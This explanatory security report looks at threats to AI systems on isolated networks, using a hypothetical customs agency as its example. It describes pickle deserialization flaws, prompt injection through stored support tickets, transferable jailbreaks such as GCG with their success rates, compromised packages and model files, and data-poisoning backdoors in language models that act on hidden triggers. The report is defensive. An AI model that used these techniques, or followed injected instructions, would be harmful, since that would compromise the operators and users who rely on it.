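There is less evidence of attackers trying to run their own code. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes nearly 600 attack requests in the six weeks after a flaw was disclosed in LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to different AI providers. The requests came from eight addresses and progressed from simple tests to attempts to escape a sandbox and run system commands. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that Wiz ran decoys for 90 days and also saw attackers try to run code through exposed MCP servers.

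Decoys can record attempts at this, but not how often it works on real servers. At least one attempt on a real gateway succeeded. Help Net Security mentions an attacker who exploited a LiteLLM flaw, among the cases from Google and Mandiant. An isolated system may well use such a gateway to separate its users from its models, so gateways need updates as much as inference servers do.

#### What exposed servers can tell operators of isolated ones

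Honeypots are poor evidence about well-isolated systems. Researchers put them on the public internet, usually without a password, so that attackers will find them. The people who find them are mostly scanning the whole internet for anything open, which includes about 175,000 Ollama servers in more than 130 countries, according to a count cited by Sysdig. A well-isolated server would not appear in such a scan. Its most likely attackers would have chosen it in advance, as Stuxnet's makers chose Natanz, and would have no reason to test their methods on a decoy.

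The figures are more useful for judging mistakes. Suppose a technician at the customs agency connects a server to the internet for an afternoon to download a large update. The decoy that Kaspersky described was listed after three hours and receiving probes after four. An afternoon could therefore be long enough for a stranger to find the server and, if its request interface has no password, start using it immediately.

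## What does an attacker gain when code or a model has been copied?

Even a server that internet scans can't find usually runs public software, so an attacker can look for flaws in other copies of that software or practise on their own copy. How much they gain depends on how far flaws spread through copied code and how well an attack on one copy works on another.

### How the ShadowMQ flaw spread

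Oligo Security found a flaw, which it named ShadowMQ, in inference servers from Meta, NVIDIA, Microsoft and several open-source projects. The servers used ZeroMQ, a library for sending messages between programs, and accepted messages in a format that can carry instructions as well as data. Anyone who could reach the messaging connection could run code on the server.

The format is Python's pickle. A running program holds its data as objects, such as a list of requests or a table of intermediate results. To send an object to another machine, the program turns it into a string of bytes, and the receiver rebuilds the object from them, a step called deserialization. In a simpler format such as JSON, the bytes can describe only basic data such as text, numbers and lists, and the receiving program's code determines what happens to them. Pickle can rebuild far more kinds of object because, as the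 US vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC explains, its bytes also contain instructions that Python carries out as it reads them. A malicious sender can include an instruction that starts another program. That instruction runs during the rebuilding, before the receiver can inspect the finished object.

Oligo first found the flaw in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for running its Llama models. Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050* traces it to a function, then about eight years old, that receives a ZeroMQ message and unpickles it in one step. Llama Stack used this function on a connection that did not check who was sending. Meta released a fix 11 days after Oligo's report and rated the severity at 6.3 out of 10, while the security company Snyk rated it 9.3. The ZeroMQ library's maintainer agreed that the function was only for trusted senders, and the project added a warning to its documentation.

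Oligo then looked for the same pattern elsewhere. In *ShadowMQ*, Lumelsky (2025) reports nearly identical code in several other servers and says developers copied some files line for line. The vulnerable file in SGLang opens with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Lumelsky gives evidence of copying only among these three, and doesn't show that anyone copied from Llama Stack or where NVIDIA's version came from. Some developers may have made the same mistake independently by using the same convenient function.

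| Software | CVE number (entry in the public catalogue of flaws) | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Left the old engine unrepaired and relied on a new default engine without the flaw |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a cryptographic check on messages |
| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with a safer format in June 2025 |
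| SGLang | None in Lumelsky's report | Had made only incomplete repairs by November 2025 |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft research software) | None in Lumelsky's report | Had not repaired it by November 2025 |

Some of these fixes were less complete than they seemed. Lumelsky counts vLLM as fixed, but the CVE Program's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2025) records that the maintainers decided not to fix the old engine. They thought few people used the configuration that exposed the flaw, and advised those who did to keep their servers on a secure network. The project's advisory, vLLM (2025), lists 0.10.0 as the patched version, so an isolated system with an older copy could still have the flaw if its operator had turned on the old engine. vLLM's optional connection to another program, Mooncake, also used pickle. OSV's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) rates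 the resulting flaw 9.8 out of 10, partly because the server listened for messages on every network it was attached to.

In March 2026, CERT/CC published two SGLang flaws of the same kind. They exist only when the operator has turned on certain functions, and version 0.5.10 fixes them. In May, according to the security company Corgea, NVIDIA disclosed two more unsafe uses of pickle in TensorRT-LLM, where it had already fixed one in 2025. For at least one of the two, NVIDIA kept pickle but restricted it to a short list of approved object types.

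Oligo demonstrated working attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, though an open connection does not prove that the program behind it unpickles what it receives. Nobody has documented a real attack through these flaws. CISA noted no exploitation of the Llama Stack flaw, according to GCVE's *CVE-2024-50050* (2024), but it made that assessment the day after the entry appeared, so the assessment does not cover later attacks.

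On an isolated system, this messaging normally runs between machines inside the boundary, so ShadowMQ would not get an attacker across an air gap. It could, however, let an attacker who controls one server take over the whole group. According to the CVE Program, an attacker who already controls the main server can use the vLLM flaw to take over the other servers that share the model.

### Copied example code

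Developers also copy code that its publishers meant only as an example. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes a flaw in a small program that Anthropic published to show how a model could use an SQLite database through the Model Context Protocol. The program pasted the user's text directly into database commands, so a user who included database syntax could change what a command did. This flaw, called SQL injection, is old, and the standard remedy is to send the user's text to the database separately from the command. In Trend Micro's illustration, an attacker uses a support ticket to store text in the database. An AI assistant later follows that text as instructions (prompt injection) and emails customer records to the attacker.

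Trend Micro reported the flaw in June 2025. Anthropic had archived the program two weeks earlier and planned no fix, replying that a retired demonstration was out of scope.

Trend Micro says that developers had forked the SQLite server more than 5,000 times, but this figure can't show how many organisations run the flawed program. A fork is a personal copy of a repository on the code-hosting site GitHub. GitHub counts forks of whole repositories, and the SQLite server was only one part of a larger one. A directory page, MCP Servers' *Sqlite*, shows 5,900 forks for the entire repository. On the repository's front page, the Model Context Protocol project lists 20 example servers, 13 of them now archived, and warns that they are for teaching and not for production use. Many of the people who forked the repository may have wanted a different server, or only wanted to suggest a change.

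Download counts are a somewhat better guide to how much a program is used. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) examined a related example server for PostgreSQL databases, which was supposed to let a model read data but never change it. A request containing several commands could switch that protection off. Anthropic had retired the flawed package, but it was still getting 21,000 downloads a week. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of users is probably much lower, but the program was clearly still in use. A package proxy would fetch it like any other package unless the operator had left it off the approved list.

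Example code that its publisher still maintains can also have flaws. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026) reports several in another reference server, affecting all default installations of versions released before 18 December 2025.

A more careful measurement of how far a flawed example can spread comes from web software, not AI servers. In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi (2025) traced a few lines of JavaScript that give visitors access to the files in one folder but do not block requests for files outside it. The earliest copy they found dated from 2010, and the code had since spread through question-and-answer sites and programming courses. They confirmed that the flaw was exploitable in 1,756 open-source projects.

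Chatbots had also learned the flawed code. When the researchers asked several chatbots for a program of this kind, 76 of 80 answers were vulnerable, and 56 of 80 were still vulnerable when they asked for secure code. The chatbots included GPT-3.5 and others from the same period, so newer ones may do better.

### The arithmetic of shared flaws

Suppose there are six inference servers, each with a 10 per cent chance of having an exploitable flaw. If their developers wrote all the code independently, the chance that at least one server has a flaw is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent, and the chance that all six do is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

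Now suppose that all six servers use the same module and that any flaw would be in that module. Either every server has the flaw or none does, so both chances are 10 per cent. The expected number of flawed servers is six times 0.1, or 0.6, whether or not they share the module, but sharing it makes them fail together.

Real servers are somewhere between these extremes. The middle row of the table shows a hypothetical case in which a shared module has a 5 per cent chance of a flaw, and each server's own code raises that server's total chance of a flaw to 10 per cent.

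| How the six servers get their code | At least one has a flaw | All six have a flaw | Expected number with a flaw | If one has a flaw, chance that a given other one does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely separate | 47% | 1 in a million | 0.6 | 10% |
| Partly shared | 31% | 5% | 0.6 | 53% |
| Entirely shared | 10% | 10% | 0.6 | 100% |

An operator who runs only one of these servers has the same 10 per cent risk in every row. The attacker's reward for searching does change, because one discovery may work against every organisation that uses any of the six. The last column matters once somebody has found a flaw. After Oligo found the problem in Llama Stack, it had good reason to check similar servers, and an attacker who reads the disclosure can check them too.

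Sharing code also weakens backups. Suppose the customs agency ran two different inference servers and compared their answers, so that an attacker would have to take over both. If each server has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw, the chance that both do is 1 per cent when their code is entirely separate, but 10 per cent when it is entirely shared. In the shared case, the second server adds no protection against this kind of attack. The agency would need to know where the code came from, since two products with different names may contain the same files.

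### Rehearsing on a copy

An attacker who has a copy can test an attack on it as often as they like. They can read the source code, watch what happens in memory, restart after every crash and adjust the attack until it works. A failed attempt on the real target may crash a program, leave a record in a log or alert an administrator. As with Stuxnet's replica equipment, rehearsal matters most when the attacker has to plant the means of control and may get only one attempt.

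Akhoundali and colleagues set out to find and repair flaws, but in effect they also measured how much an attacker gains by testing an attack on copied code first. Their automated system collected code from 40,546 projects, and a scanning program marked 8,397 samples as possibly vulnerable. The system managed to start 4,489 of these in containers on the researchers' own machines and attacked each one. The attack worked on 1,756, or 39 per cent, so an attacker who relied on the scan alone would have failed in most attempts.

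However, the copy has to match the target closely. The vLLM flaw matters only where an operator uses the old engine across several machines, and the SGLang flaws matter only where certain functions are turned on. An attacker might learn such details from a purchasing notice, a job advertisement or an error log a technician has taken outside. Operators can make rehearsal harder by keeping versions and settings private, but they should assume that a determined attacker will find them out or test several likely combinations.

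An attacker rehearsing against a model looks for an input that produces the answer they want, since there may be no programming mistake to find. If they only have a remote connection, they have to guess inputs and read the replies. A copy of the weights lets them calculate how a small change in the input would alter the probability of that answer, and a program can use that calculation to search for the input automatically.

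### Attacks that transfer from one model to another

If the target's weights are secret, an attacker can use an open model to search for an input that might also work on the target. Researchers mostly study this with jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model answer requests its developers trained it to refuse.

The standard method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. It adds a string of text to a request and looks for the string that maximises p(y | x), the probability that the model will begin its answer to the input x with y, a cooperative opening such as "Sure, here is". The program uses the weights to guide changes to the string, piece by piece, and keeps those that raise the probability. Zou and colleagues found that strings built on open models could also work on models whose weights they did not have.

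*TAO-Attack* (2026) repeated their set-up with an improved search. It built one string on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and tried it unchanged on several commercial models. The string worked on 82 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were low. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, so its result mainly shows how vulnerable models of that generation were.

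Newer commercial models resist attacks better, though not completely. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) tested attacks on GPT-5. None of the existing methods ever succeeded, but the paper's own method succeeded 18.67 per cent of the time. In many of the failures, the model had begun to give the harmful answer before a separate filter blocked it. An open model downloaded for an isolated system has no such filter unless the organisation installs one.

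These percentages also depend heavily on the test used. In *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), the same method succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo 69 per cent of the time on one set of requests and 20 per cent on another.

Altered images can also transfer between models, which would concern a customs agency that reads scanned documents. An attacker changes a picture so that a model describes it as something else. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) compared several ways of using open models to make such images. One earlier method, M-Attack-v2, succeeded on 39.5 per cent of attempts against GPT-4o and 5.5 per cent against the newer GPT-5.4. It succeeded on 21.5 per cent against Claude 4.6 and 23.5 per cent against Claude 4.7, so a newer version was not always more resistant.

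#### Private versions of open models

Those experiments used commercial models, while an isolated system is more likely to run an open model that its operator has fine-tuned, or trained further, on private data. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who has the public model and knows that the target is a fine-tuned version of it, but cannot send the target questions or see its answers. Someone attacking through an air gap is in a similar position.

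Tan and colleagues used GCG to build jailbreaks on several public models, then tried each jailbreak on five fine-tuned versions of every model. The jailbreaks worked significantly better on versions of the model they came from than on versions of unrelated models, because fine-tuning had left much of the original weakness in place. They could also predict which jailbreaks would carry over by looking only at the public model's internal activity, and they used those predictions to build better ones.

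*Snare* (2026) seems to contradict this. It reports almost no transfer in either direction between a base model and versions adapted with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights. But the adapted versions appear to have been trained with the paper's own defence against such attacks, which would explain the difference. Ordinary fine-tuning for a task should not count as protection, but training aimed at this attack may help.

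The relative size of the two models may matter too. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that attacks developed on stronger open models often worked on smaller ones, but much less often the other way round. An isolated system with limited hardware may have to run a small model, while the attacker can develop attacks on a large one. The pattern has exceptions. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) transferred attacks from a model with half a billion weights to one with eight billion, using a fraction of the computing that a search on the larger model would have taken.

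Jailbreak rates are an imperfect measure of the risk to an isolated system. A smuggler needs the customs model only to misread an invoice or leave a container off the inspection list, not to break its safety rules. That could be easier than a jailbreak, since developers train models to refuse harmful requests rather than to detect deceptive shipping documents, but the jailbreak experiments did not test it. A low success rate also gives less protection when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each altered document had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one of twenty would work is about 68 per cent. Real attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, because whatever causes one to fail may cause the others to fail too.

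### The case for open code

Supporters of open-source software argue that public code is safer because more people inspect and repair it. Oligo, an outside company, found the Llama Stack flaw in public code, and Meta fixed it within two weeks. The security company Akamai used an automated tool to review about 300 official MCP servers and found vulnerabilities in three projects' servers. Secret code would have been harder for these outsiders to check, and it can also spread flaws, since several manufacturers may buy the same code from one supplier.

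A copy can be safer than the original. On 9 April 2025, Datadog sent its fix for the PostgreSQL server to Zed Industries, which maintained its own fork, and Zed released a patched version the same day. Anthropic fixed the code in its own repository on 29 May, but the package people were downloading still had the flaw in August.

But inspection does not always lead to repair. In 2012 a developer pointed out the flaw in the widely copied JavaScript, and others did so in 2014 and 2018. Some readers tested the code and declared it safe, probably because they used ordinary web browsers, which tidy up the malicious address before sending it. When Akhoundali and colleagues sent full details and repairs to 464 projects, only 63 fixed the problem. Among very popular projects, 13 of 31 did.

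The argument for open code is therefore strongest for well-known packages with active maintainers. It is weaker for code pasted into another project, because a fix to the original does not reach the copy unless somebody notices the connection. The customs agency might learn of a flaw in vLLM and bring in a new version on the next monthly drive, but it would be much less likely to realise that another of its programs contained an old piece of vLLM.

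## How can packages, updates and model files carry an attack inside?

The monthly drive that brings the customs agency its security fixes could also bring in an attack. An attacker doesn't have to reach the locked room if they can alter something in the system's supply chain, meaning the outside sources of its software, model files, data and hardware. The agency's staff then carry the altered file across the boundary.

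### From the author to the isolated machine

Suppose the agency decides to install the LiteLLM gateway. The package goes through five places on its way to the locked room, and somebody could replace or alter it at each of them:

1. The maintainer's account. Most Python packages come from a public registry, the Python Package Index (PyPI). Anyone who can publish as the maintainer can release a new version under the real name. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) notes that publishers have needed a second proof of identity as well as a password since the beginning of 2024. But programs that publish automatically often use a token, a secret code that keeps working until somebody cancels it.
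2. The build system. Many projects have an automated service that tests the code, assembles the package and uploads it. The service holds publishing credentials and also runs other people's programs, which might steal them.
3. The public registry. Anyone can register an unused name, and people add 700 to 800 new projects to PyPI every day. An attacker can pick a name that resembles a popular package, or one that an organisation uses only internally.
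4. The package proxy. It may go on supplying its stored copy of a malicious version after the registry has removed the original. An intruder who can write to the proxy can also replace the packages there.
5. The transfer medium. Malware on the office computer that prepares the drive can swap a file before anyone copies it, and a person who handles the drive can do so afterwards.

Comparing checksums detects a change at the proxy or on the drive only if the expected checksum came from the publisher by a separate path. It can't detect a change made before publication.

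Attackers can also alter model files in transit. *Pickle in the Middle*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, describes a flaw in Google's software for uploading models to its Vertex AI cloud service. The software gave the storage area a predictable name and did not check who owned it, so an outsider could have poisoned a customer's model during the upload and run code on the servers that loaded it. Google has since fixed the flaw.

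### The PyTorch package of December 2022

PyTorch is a widely used library for building and running neural networks. Its developers publish stable releases and nightly ones, which contain their latest unfinished work. In December 2022, the nightly version for Linux depended on a package called torchtriton, which the developers supplied from their own registry. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the public registry PyPI. Python's package installer, pip, gave PyPI priority over the developers' registry, so it installed the malicious package.

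PyTorch told everyone who had used pip to install its Linux nightly version between 25 and 30 December to remove it at once, because the installation included a malicious package. The stable releases were safe. The package collected the user's name, the machine's settings, login keys for other machines and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It sent this data out in DNS queries, the lookups that turn an internet name into a numerical address. Some private networks block ordinary web traffic but still allow these lookups, so blocking the web alone might not have stopped the theft.

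The number of victims is unclear. The malicious program ran only when a user's code loaded the package, which PyTorch did not do by default, so some people who installed it may never have run it. Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022) reports that the uploader said they meant no harm and had deleted the data.

PyTorch's developers switched to a dependency with a different name and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat. They also told users to clear pip's stored copies. An operator with a package proxy would have had to clear the proxy's copies too.

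### The LiteLLM package of March 2026

On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, apparently after getting in through a security tool. LiteLLM's build system used Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws, without specifying a version. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer say they believe a compromised copy of Trivy read the publishing credentials during a scan (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). It could do this because all the build steps shared one environment, where the credentials were permanently available.

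The attackers seem to have uploaded their packages directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's developers found nothing malicious in the project's main source code, so reading it would not have revealed the attack. The published packages searched for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Datadog Security Labs advises anyone who installed them to look for signs of theft and signs that the attackers kept access.

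The maintainers and the registry disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure fits the downloads better. At LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute across all versions, 40 minutes would produce about 68,000 installations, but PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions alone. The number of affected organisations is probably much smaller than the number of downloads.

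PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. Users who had specified an older version did not receive the malicious code. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made bundle of the program and the software it needs, was also unaffected because it specifies exact versions. But some people who had never chosen LiteLLM could have received it because another program they installed, such as a framework for AI agents, depends on it.

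LiteLLM's developers cancelled the exposed credentials, paused releases and published a clean version on 30 March. They also began separating the build steps, replacing permanent credentials with short-lived ones and signing their container images.

### Model files that run code

Operators expect software packages to run code, but they may not realize that some model files can too. PyTorch's traditional format for saving models uses pickle, the format behind the ShadowMQ flaw, so a malicious model file can start a program on the inference server while the file is loading.

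Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and were still finding some a year later. Loading a model made with Keras, another library for building models, could also run code, because its Lambda layers let a developer include a short Python function in the model. Newer versions have a safe mode to prevent this, but an attacker may get round it by supplying the model in an older format that Keras still accepts.

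Scanning files for malicious instructions helps only if the scanner can read the files. Cybersecurity Help's *Malicious ML models exploit Pickle serialization flaw to evade detection* describes two models on Hugging Face that evaded security tools because their files used an unusual kind of compression. The models were probably demonstrations, not part of a real attack. A stricter method is to allow only a short list of harmless operations. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) presents a tool that does this when a program loads a pickle file.

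The safetensors file format is safer because it has no way to store commands for the loader to run. Each file begins with a list that gives the name, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest is numbers, which the loader copies into memory. To run code, a malicious file would need to exploit a bug in the loader. The weights could still contain a backdoor, because the loader has no way to check that the numbers are the right ones.

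Safetensors does not protect the other files that usually come with a model download. One of these is the chat template, which arranges the operator's instructions and the user's question into the text the model reads. Someone who edited the template could add a hidden instruction to every request without changing the weights. Templates are also small programs, so the software that runs them needs to limit what they can do.

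A model's configuration file can point the loader to extra Python files. Developers of a new kind of model often supply such files because the standard software doesn't support their design yet. If the operator allows this custom code, it can do anything the inference server can do, even when the weights are in a safe format. An engineer can at least read custom code and templates. The customs agency could accept weights only as safetensors files, turn off custom loading code, and have someone review every template and configuration file before it goes on the drive.

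### Breaking the isolation between customers

In 2024 Wiz published three demonstrations of attacks on commercial AI services, including Hugging Face, where many customers' models run on shared machines. Wiz altered a copy of GPT-2, an old public model, to run Wiz's code when loaded, and uploaded it to Hugging Face as a private model. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and marked dangerous ones, but still ran them because many of its users depended on the format.

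Once their code was running, the researchers used a weak setting in the surrounding cloud system to obtain credentials that could have given them access to other customers' models. In a separate Hugging Face service for hosting applications, they found they could overwrite other customers' stored container images. According to Wiz, Hugging Face strengthened its platform in response. Hugging Face also adopted Wiz's tools for finding vulnerabilities and monitoring its cloud settings.

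Replicate, another hosting company, uses a format called Cog that packages a model with the software it needs. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes an attack through a malicious Cog package. The Hacker News (2024) quotes Wiz as saying the flaw could have exposed the requests and results of all Replicate's customers. Replicate's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, 2024) says the company put a full mitigation in place within 24 hours of speaking to Wiz.

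Uploaded containers were still dangerous after that. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson, 2025) describes a different flaw that let a malicious container reach the files of the server it ran on. On Replicate, the researchers used it to reach the queue that passes users' requests to the models.

*SAPwned* describes how Wiz researchers attacked SAP AI Core, a service for training and running models, with a training job rather than a malicious model file. Customers may put their own code in these jobs. A network filter restricted the job, but SAP's settings allowed it to run under the filter's own identity, which was exempt from the rules. The researchers then used several internal services that required no login to gain control of the whole cluster, access to customers' cloud credentials and permission to change packages on SAP's internal Artifactory server. Many organisations use Artifactory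 as a package proxy, so an attacker with that permission could have poisoned software that other machines trusted.

SAP fixed the first flaw 22 days after Wiz reported it, but Wiz bypassed the fix using two new flaws. By 15 May 2024 SAP had fixed everything Wiz reported, and Wiz says nobody compromised customer data.

### The false OpenAI release

In May 2026, a Hugging Face repository posed as Privacy Filter, a genuine OpenAI release. It copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but told users to run a loading program. The AI security company HiddenLayer (2026) describes the case in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*.

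The loading program first ran decoy code that looked like a normal model loader. It then called a function that was named like an integrity check but fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. The attackers could change that command at any time, so inspecting the repository would not have revealed everything the program might do. On Windows, the command eventually installed software that stole saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, it failed without showing an error.

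The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thought these numbers were almost certainly inflated, and found that 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names in one of two automatically generated patterns. It also found six repositories under another account with nearly identical loading programs. Hugging Face removed the false release. Download counts are evidently an unreliable sign that a model is genuine, and an operator would do better to follow a link from the developer's own website.

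### Would an air gap have stopped these attacks?

An air gap would have interfered with all of these attacks, but most of the malicious files could still have crossed it on a drive.

| Case | Could it have crossed an air gap? | What would have happened inside? |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Yes, with a nightly version | It could have collected files but not sent them out |
| LiteLLM | Yes, with either malicious version | It could have collected credentials but not sent them out |
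| Wiz's models on Hugging Face and Replicate | Yes, as ordinary model downloads | Their code could have run, but the researchers could not have directed it from outside |
| Wiz's training job at SAP | Not without someone to submit it inside | An authorised user could have attacked other users |
| False OpenAI release | Yes, with the model files | The loading program could not have fetched its malware |

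Classified networks may provide shared services to many organisations, and an air gap does not stop one organisation from loading a malicious model that attacks another. The operator would need to separate users from one another as carefully as it separates the network from the internet.

The Windows computer that downloads files for the isolated system also remains exposed. If a customs agency employee had tested the fake OpenAI release on it, the malware could have stolen the passwords saved there. The attackers might then have used those passwords to tamper with later downloads.

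The PyTorch, LiteLLM and false OpenAI attacks all needed a way to send data out, but sabotage does not need one. The attackers hid their code in LiteLLM's gateway program, which passes questions to the models and returns their answers. Different code in the same place could have changed the answers, for example by removing one company from the customs agency's inspection list. It could also have deleted the document store on a particular date.

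An outsider might also be able to control when an attack runs. Wiz's altered GPT-2 answered ordinary questions normally but ran a command when it received a chosen keyword. If the customs agency were running a model like that, a smuggler could put the keyword in an invoice and wait for an officer to load the invoice into the model. The smuggler could then send commands in, but would still have no direct way to receive a reply.

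### Updating quickly or waiting

PyPI recommends a dependency cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any version published in the last few days. This gives other people time to find and report malware. PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM versions in under three hours, and a malicious version of the telnyx package, from the same campaign, in under four. A three-day wait would have kept both out. It might not have kept out the fake torchtriton package, which people could install for about five days.

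Waiting also delays security fixes, which is dangerous for exposed servers when an outline of the attack comes out on the same day as the fix, as happened with Triton. PyPI acknowledges this problem and advises operators to exempt security fixes from the wait. Dependabot and Renovate, two programs that automate updates, do this by default.

Waiting to install updates is usually safer for an isolated system, because a malicious update is one of the few ways an attacker can reach it. The exception is software that handles material from outsiders. If the customs agency's document reader has a flaw, a smuggler can exploit it with an invoice, so the agency should test and install the fix within days instead of waiting for the monthly drive.

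Even on a monthly schedule, the agency could download a version released only hours earlier. If it had downloaded the newest LiteLLM at one random moment in the month, its chance of downloading a malicious version would have been roughly one in 300. That risk is small for one package, but the agency brings in many. Taking only versions at least a week old would have eliminated the risk from this incident.

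A waiting period works only if somebody else installs the package and notices a problem. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM, the first of them 79 minutes after the upload, but malware that stays inactive for a month might produce none. The agency should use the time for its own checks. It could compare the package with the project's public source code, as LiteLLM's developers did when they checked their earlier releases. It could also run the package on a separate test machine with the clock set forward and watch for unexpected connections or file changes. This test might still miss code that, like Stuxnet, acts only when it finds its target's particular equipment or settings.

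## Can behaviour hidden in a model's weights serve an outsider?

Even if the customs agency's precautions keep malicious code from arriving with its next model, the weights could still contain a backdoor, which the agency would trigger just by using the model.

Kaplan (2026) argues in *The Mole in the Model* that organisations overlook the risk of hidden behaviour when they run foreign open-weight models on their own machines. They treat the network as the threat and stop worrying once no data leaves the building, even though the model may be operating tools inside it.

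### How a model learns a backdoor

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training it predicts the next token in a text, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. In data poisoning, an attacker adds documents in which a chosen trigger always comes before a certain kind of text, so these adjustments train the model to produce that text after the trigger. The other documents hardly ever contain the trigger, so they don't counteract this training, and the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

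Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, mostly from the public web, where anyone can publish poisoned documents. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call such poisoning a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker can't control whether the developer's filters remove the documents. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of examples. Most of these sets are private, so poisoning them usually takes an insider.

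An attacker can also bypass the developer by downloading an open-weight model, fine-tuning it on poisoned examples and publishing the result. They then have to persuade the target to use their version.

### The 250-document experiment

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. One of their studies used a rate of 0.1 per cent, at which poisoning a model with 13 billion weights would take roughly 155,000 documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents were enough.

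The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data, and gave the larger models more clean text, as developers do. Each poisoned document began with an excerpt from an ordinary one, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

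The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Training the largest models on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest did not weaken the effect, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training data.

The same pattern held for fine-tuning. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples and barely changed when the team increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

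The researchers chose gibberish partly because it is easy to measure during training, but most attackers would have little use for it. The customs agency would notice the failed translation at once, and the smuggler would gain nothing. To leave one company off the inspection list, a model has to read the documents correctly, change one judgement and still write a plausible answer. Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 documents could teach anything that complicated.

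They also did not test whether a backdoor learned from web text would survive the later training in which developers teach a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. It might not, because in their experiments further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. They acknowledge that they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

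### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Testers usually give a model a set of questions and check its answers. A backdoored model passes unless one of the questions contains the trigger. Even a string that resembled the trigger didn't expose the backdoor in the 250-document study, where the fine-tuned models still refused harmful requests.

Trying every possible trigger is impractical unless the trigger is very short. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible three-token triggers. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about four years, and the tester would find the right one after about two years on average. A fourth token would lengthen the full search to about 200,000 years. A million tests a second is optimistic, because the model has to process a prompt and write an answer each time. The tester would also have to recognise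 the bad behaviour, which is easy if the model writes gibberish but hard if it leaves a name off a list.

Some triggers are general features of the input rather than specific strings of tokens. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes several models trained to repair software flaws. They only made the repair when given code from ordinary projects, but when given code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they also inserted a line that displayed a harmless message. The models responded to file names and coding style, so there was no secret word to search for. Their training also included other operating systems, so that only Linux would set off the behaviour.

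Searching the training data might not reveal hidden behaviour either. Banerjee and Aarne describe a recent experiment in which a model learned both a trigger and a harmful response by generalising from other examples, although neither appeared in the data.

Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarises joint guidance on open-weight models from Microsoft and NVIDIA. The companies advise operators to confirm a model's origin using the publisher's digital signature before testing it, because tests can only establish how the model behaves. If there is no signature, the operator should record the model's integrity as an open risk.

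### How a backdoor acts without a live connection

An attacker using a backdoor has to get the altered model into the system and the trigger into the model's input. On an isolated system, the staff may do both in the course of their work. If the model's answer itself causes the harm, the attacker never has to send a command or receive a reply.

AISLE's models show how hidden behaviour could serve an outsider. If an engineer on an air-gapped network asked such a model to repair some kernel code, that code could trigger the model to add an extra line. The line was harmless in AISLE's demonstration, but an attacker could train a model to add a security flaw instead. The engineer would then install the flawed code, perhaps on machines outside that network that the attacker can reach.

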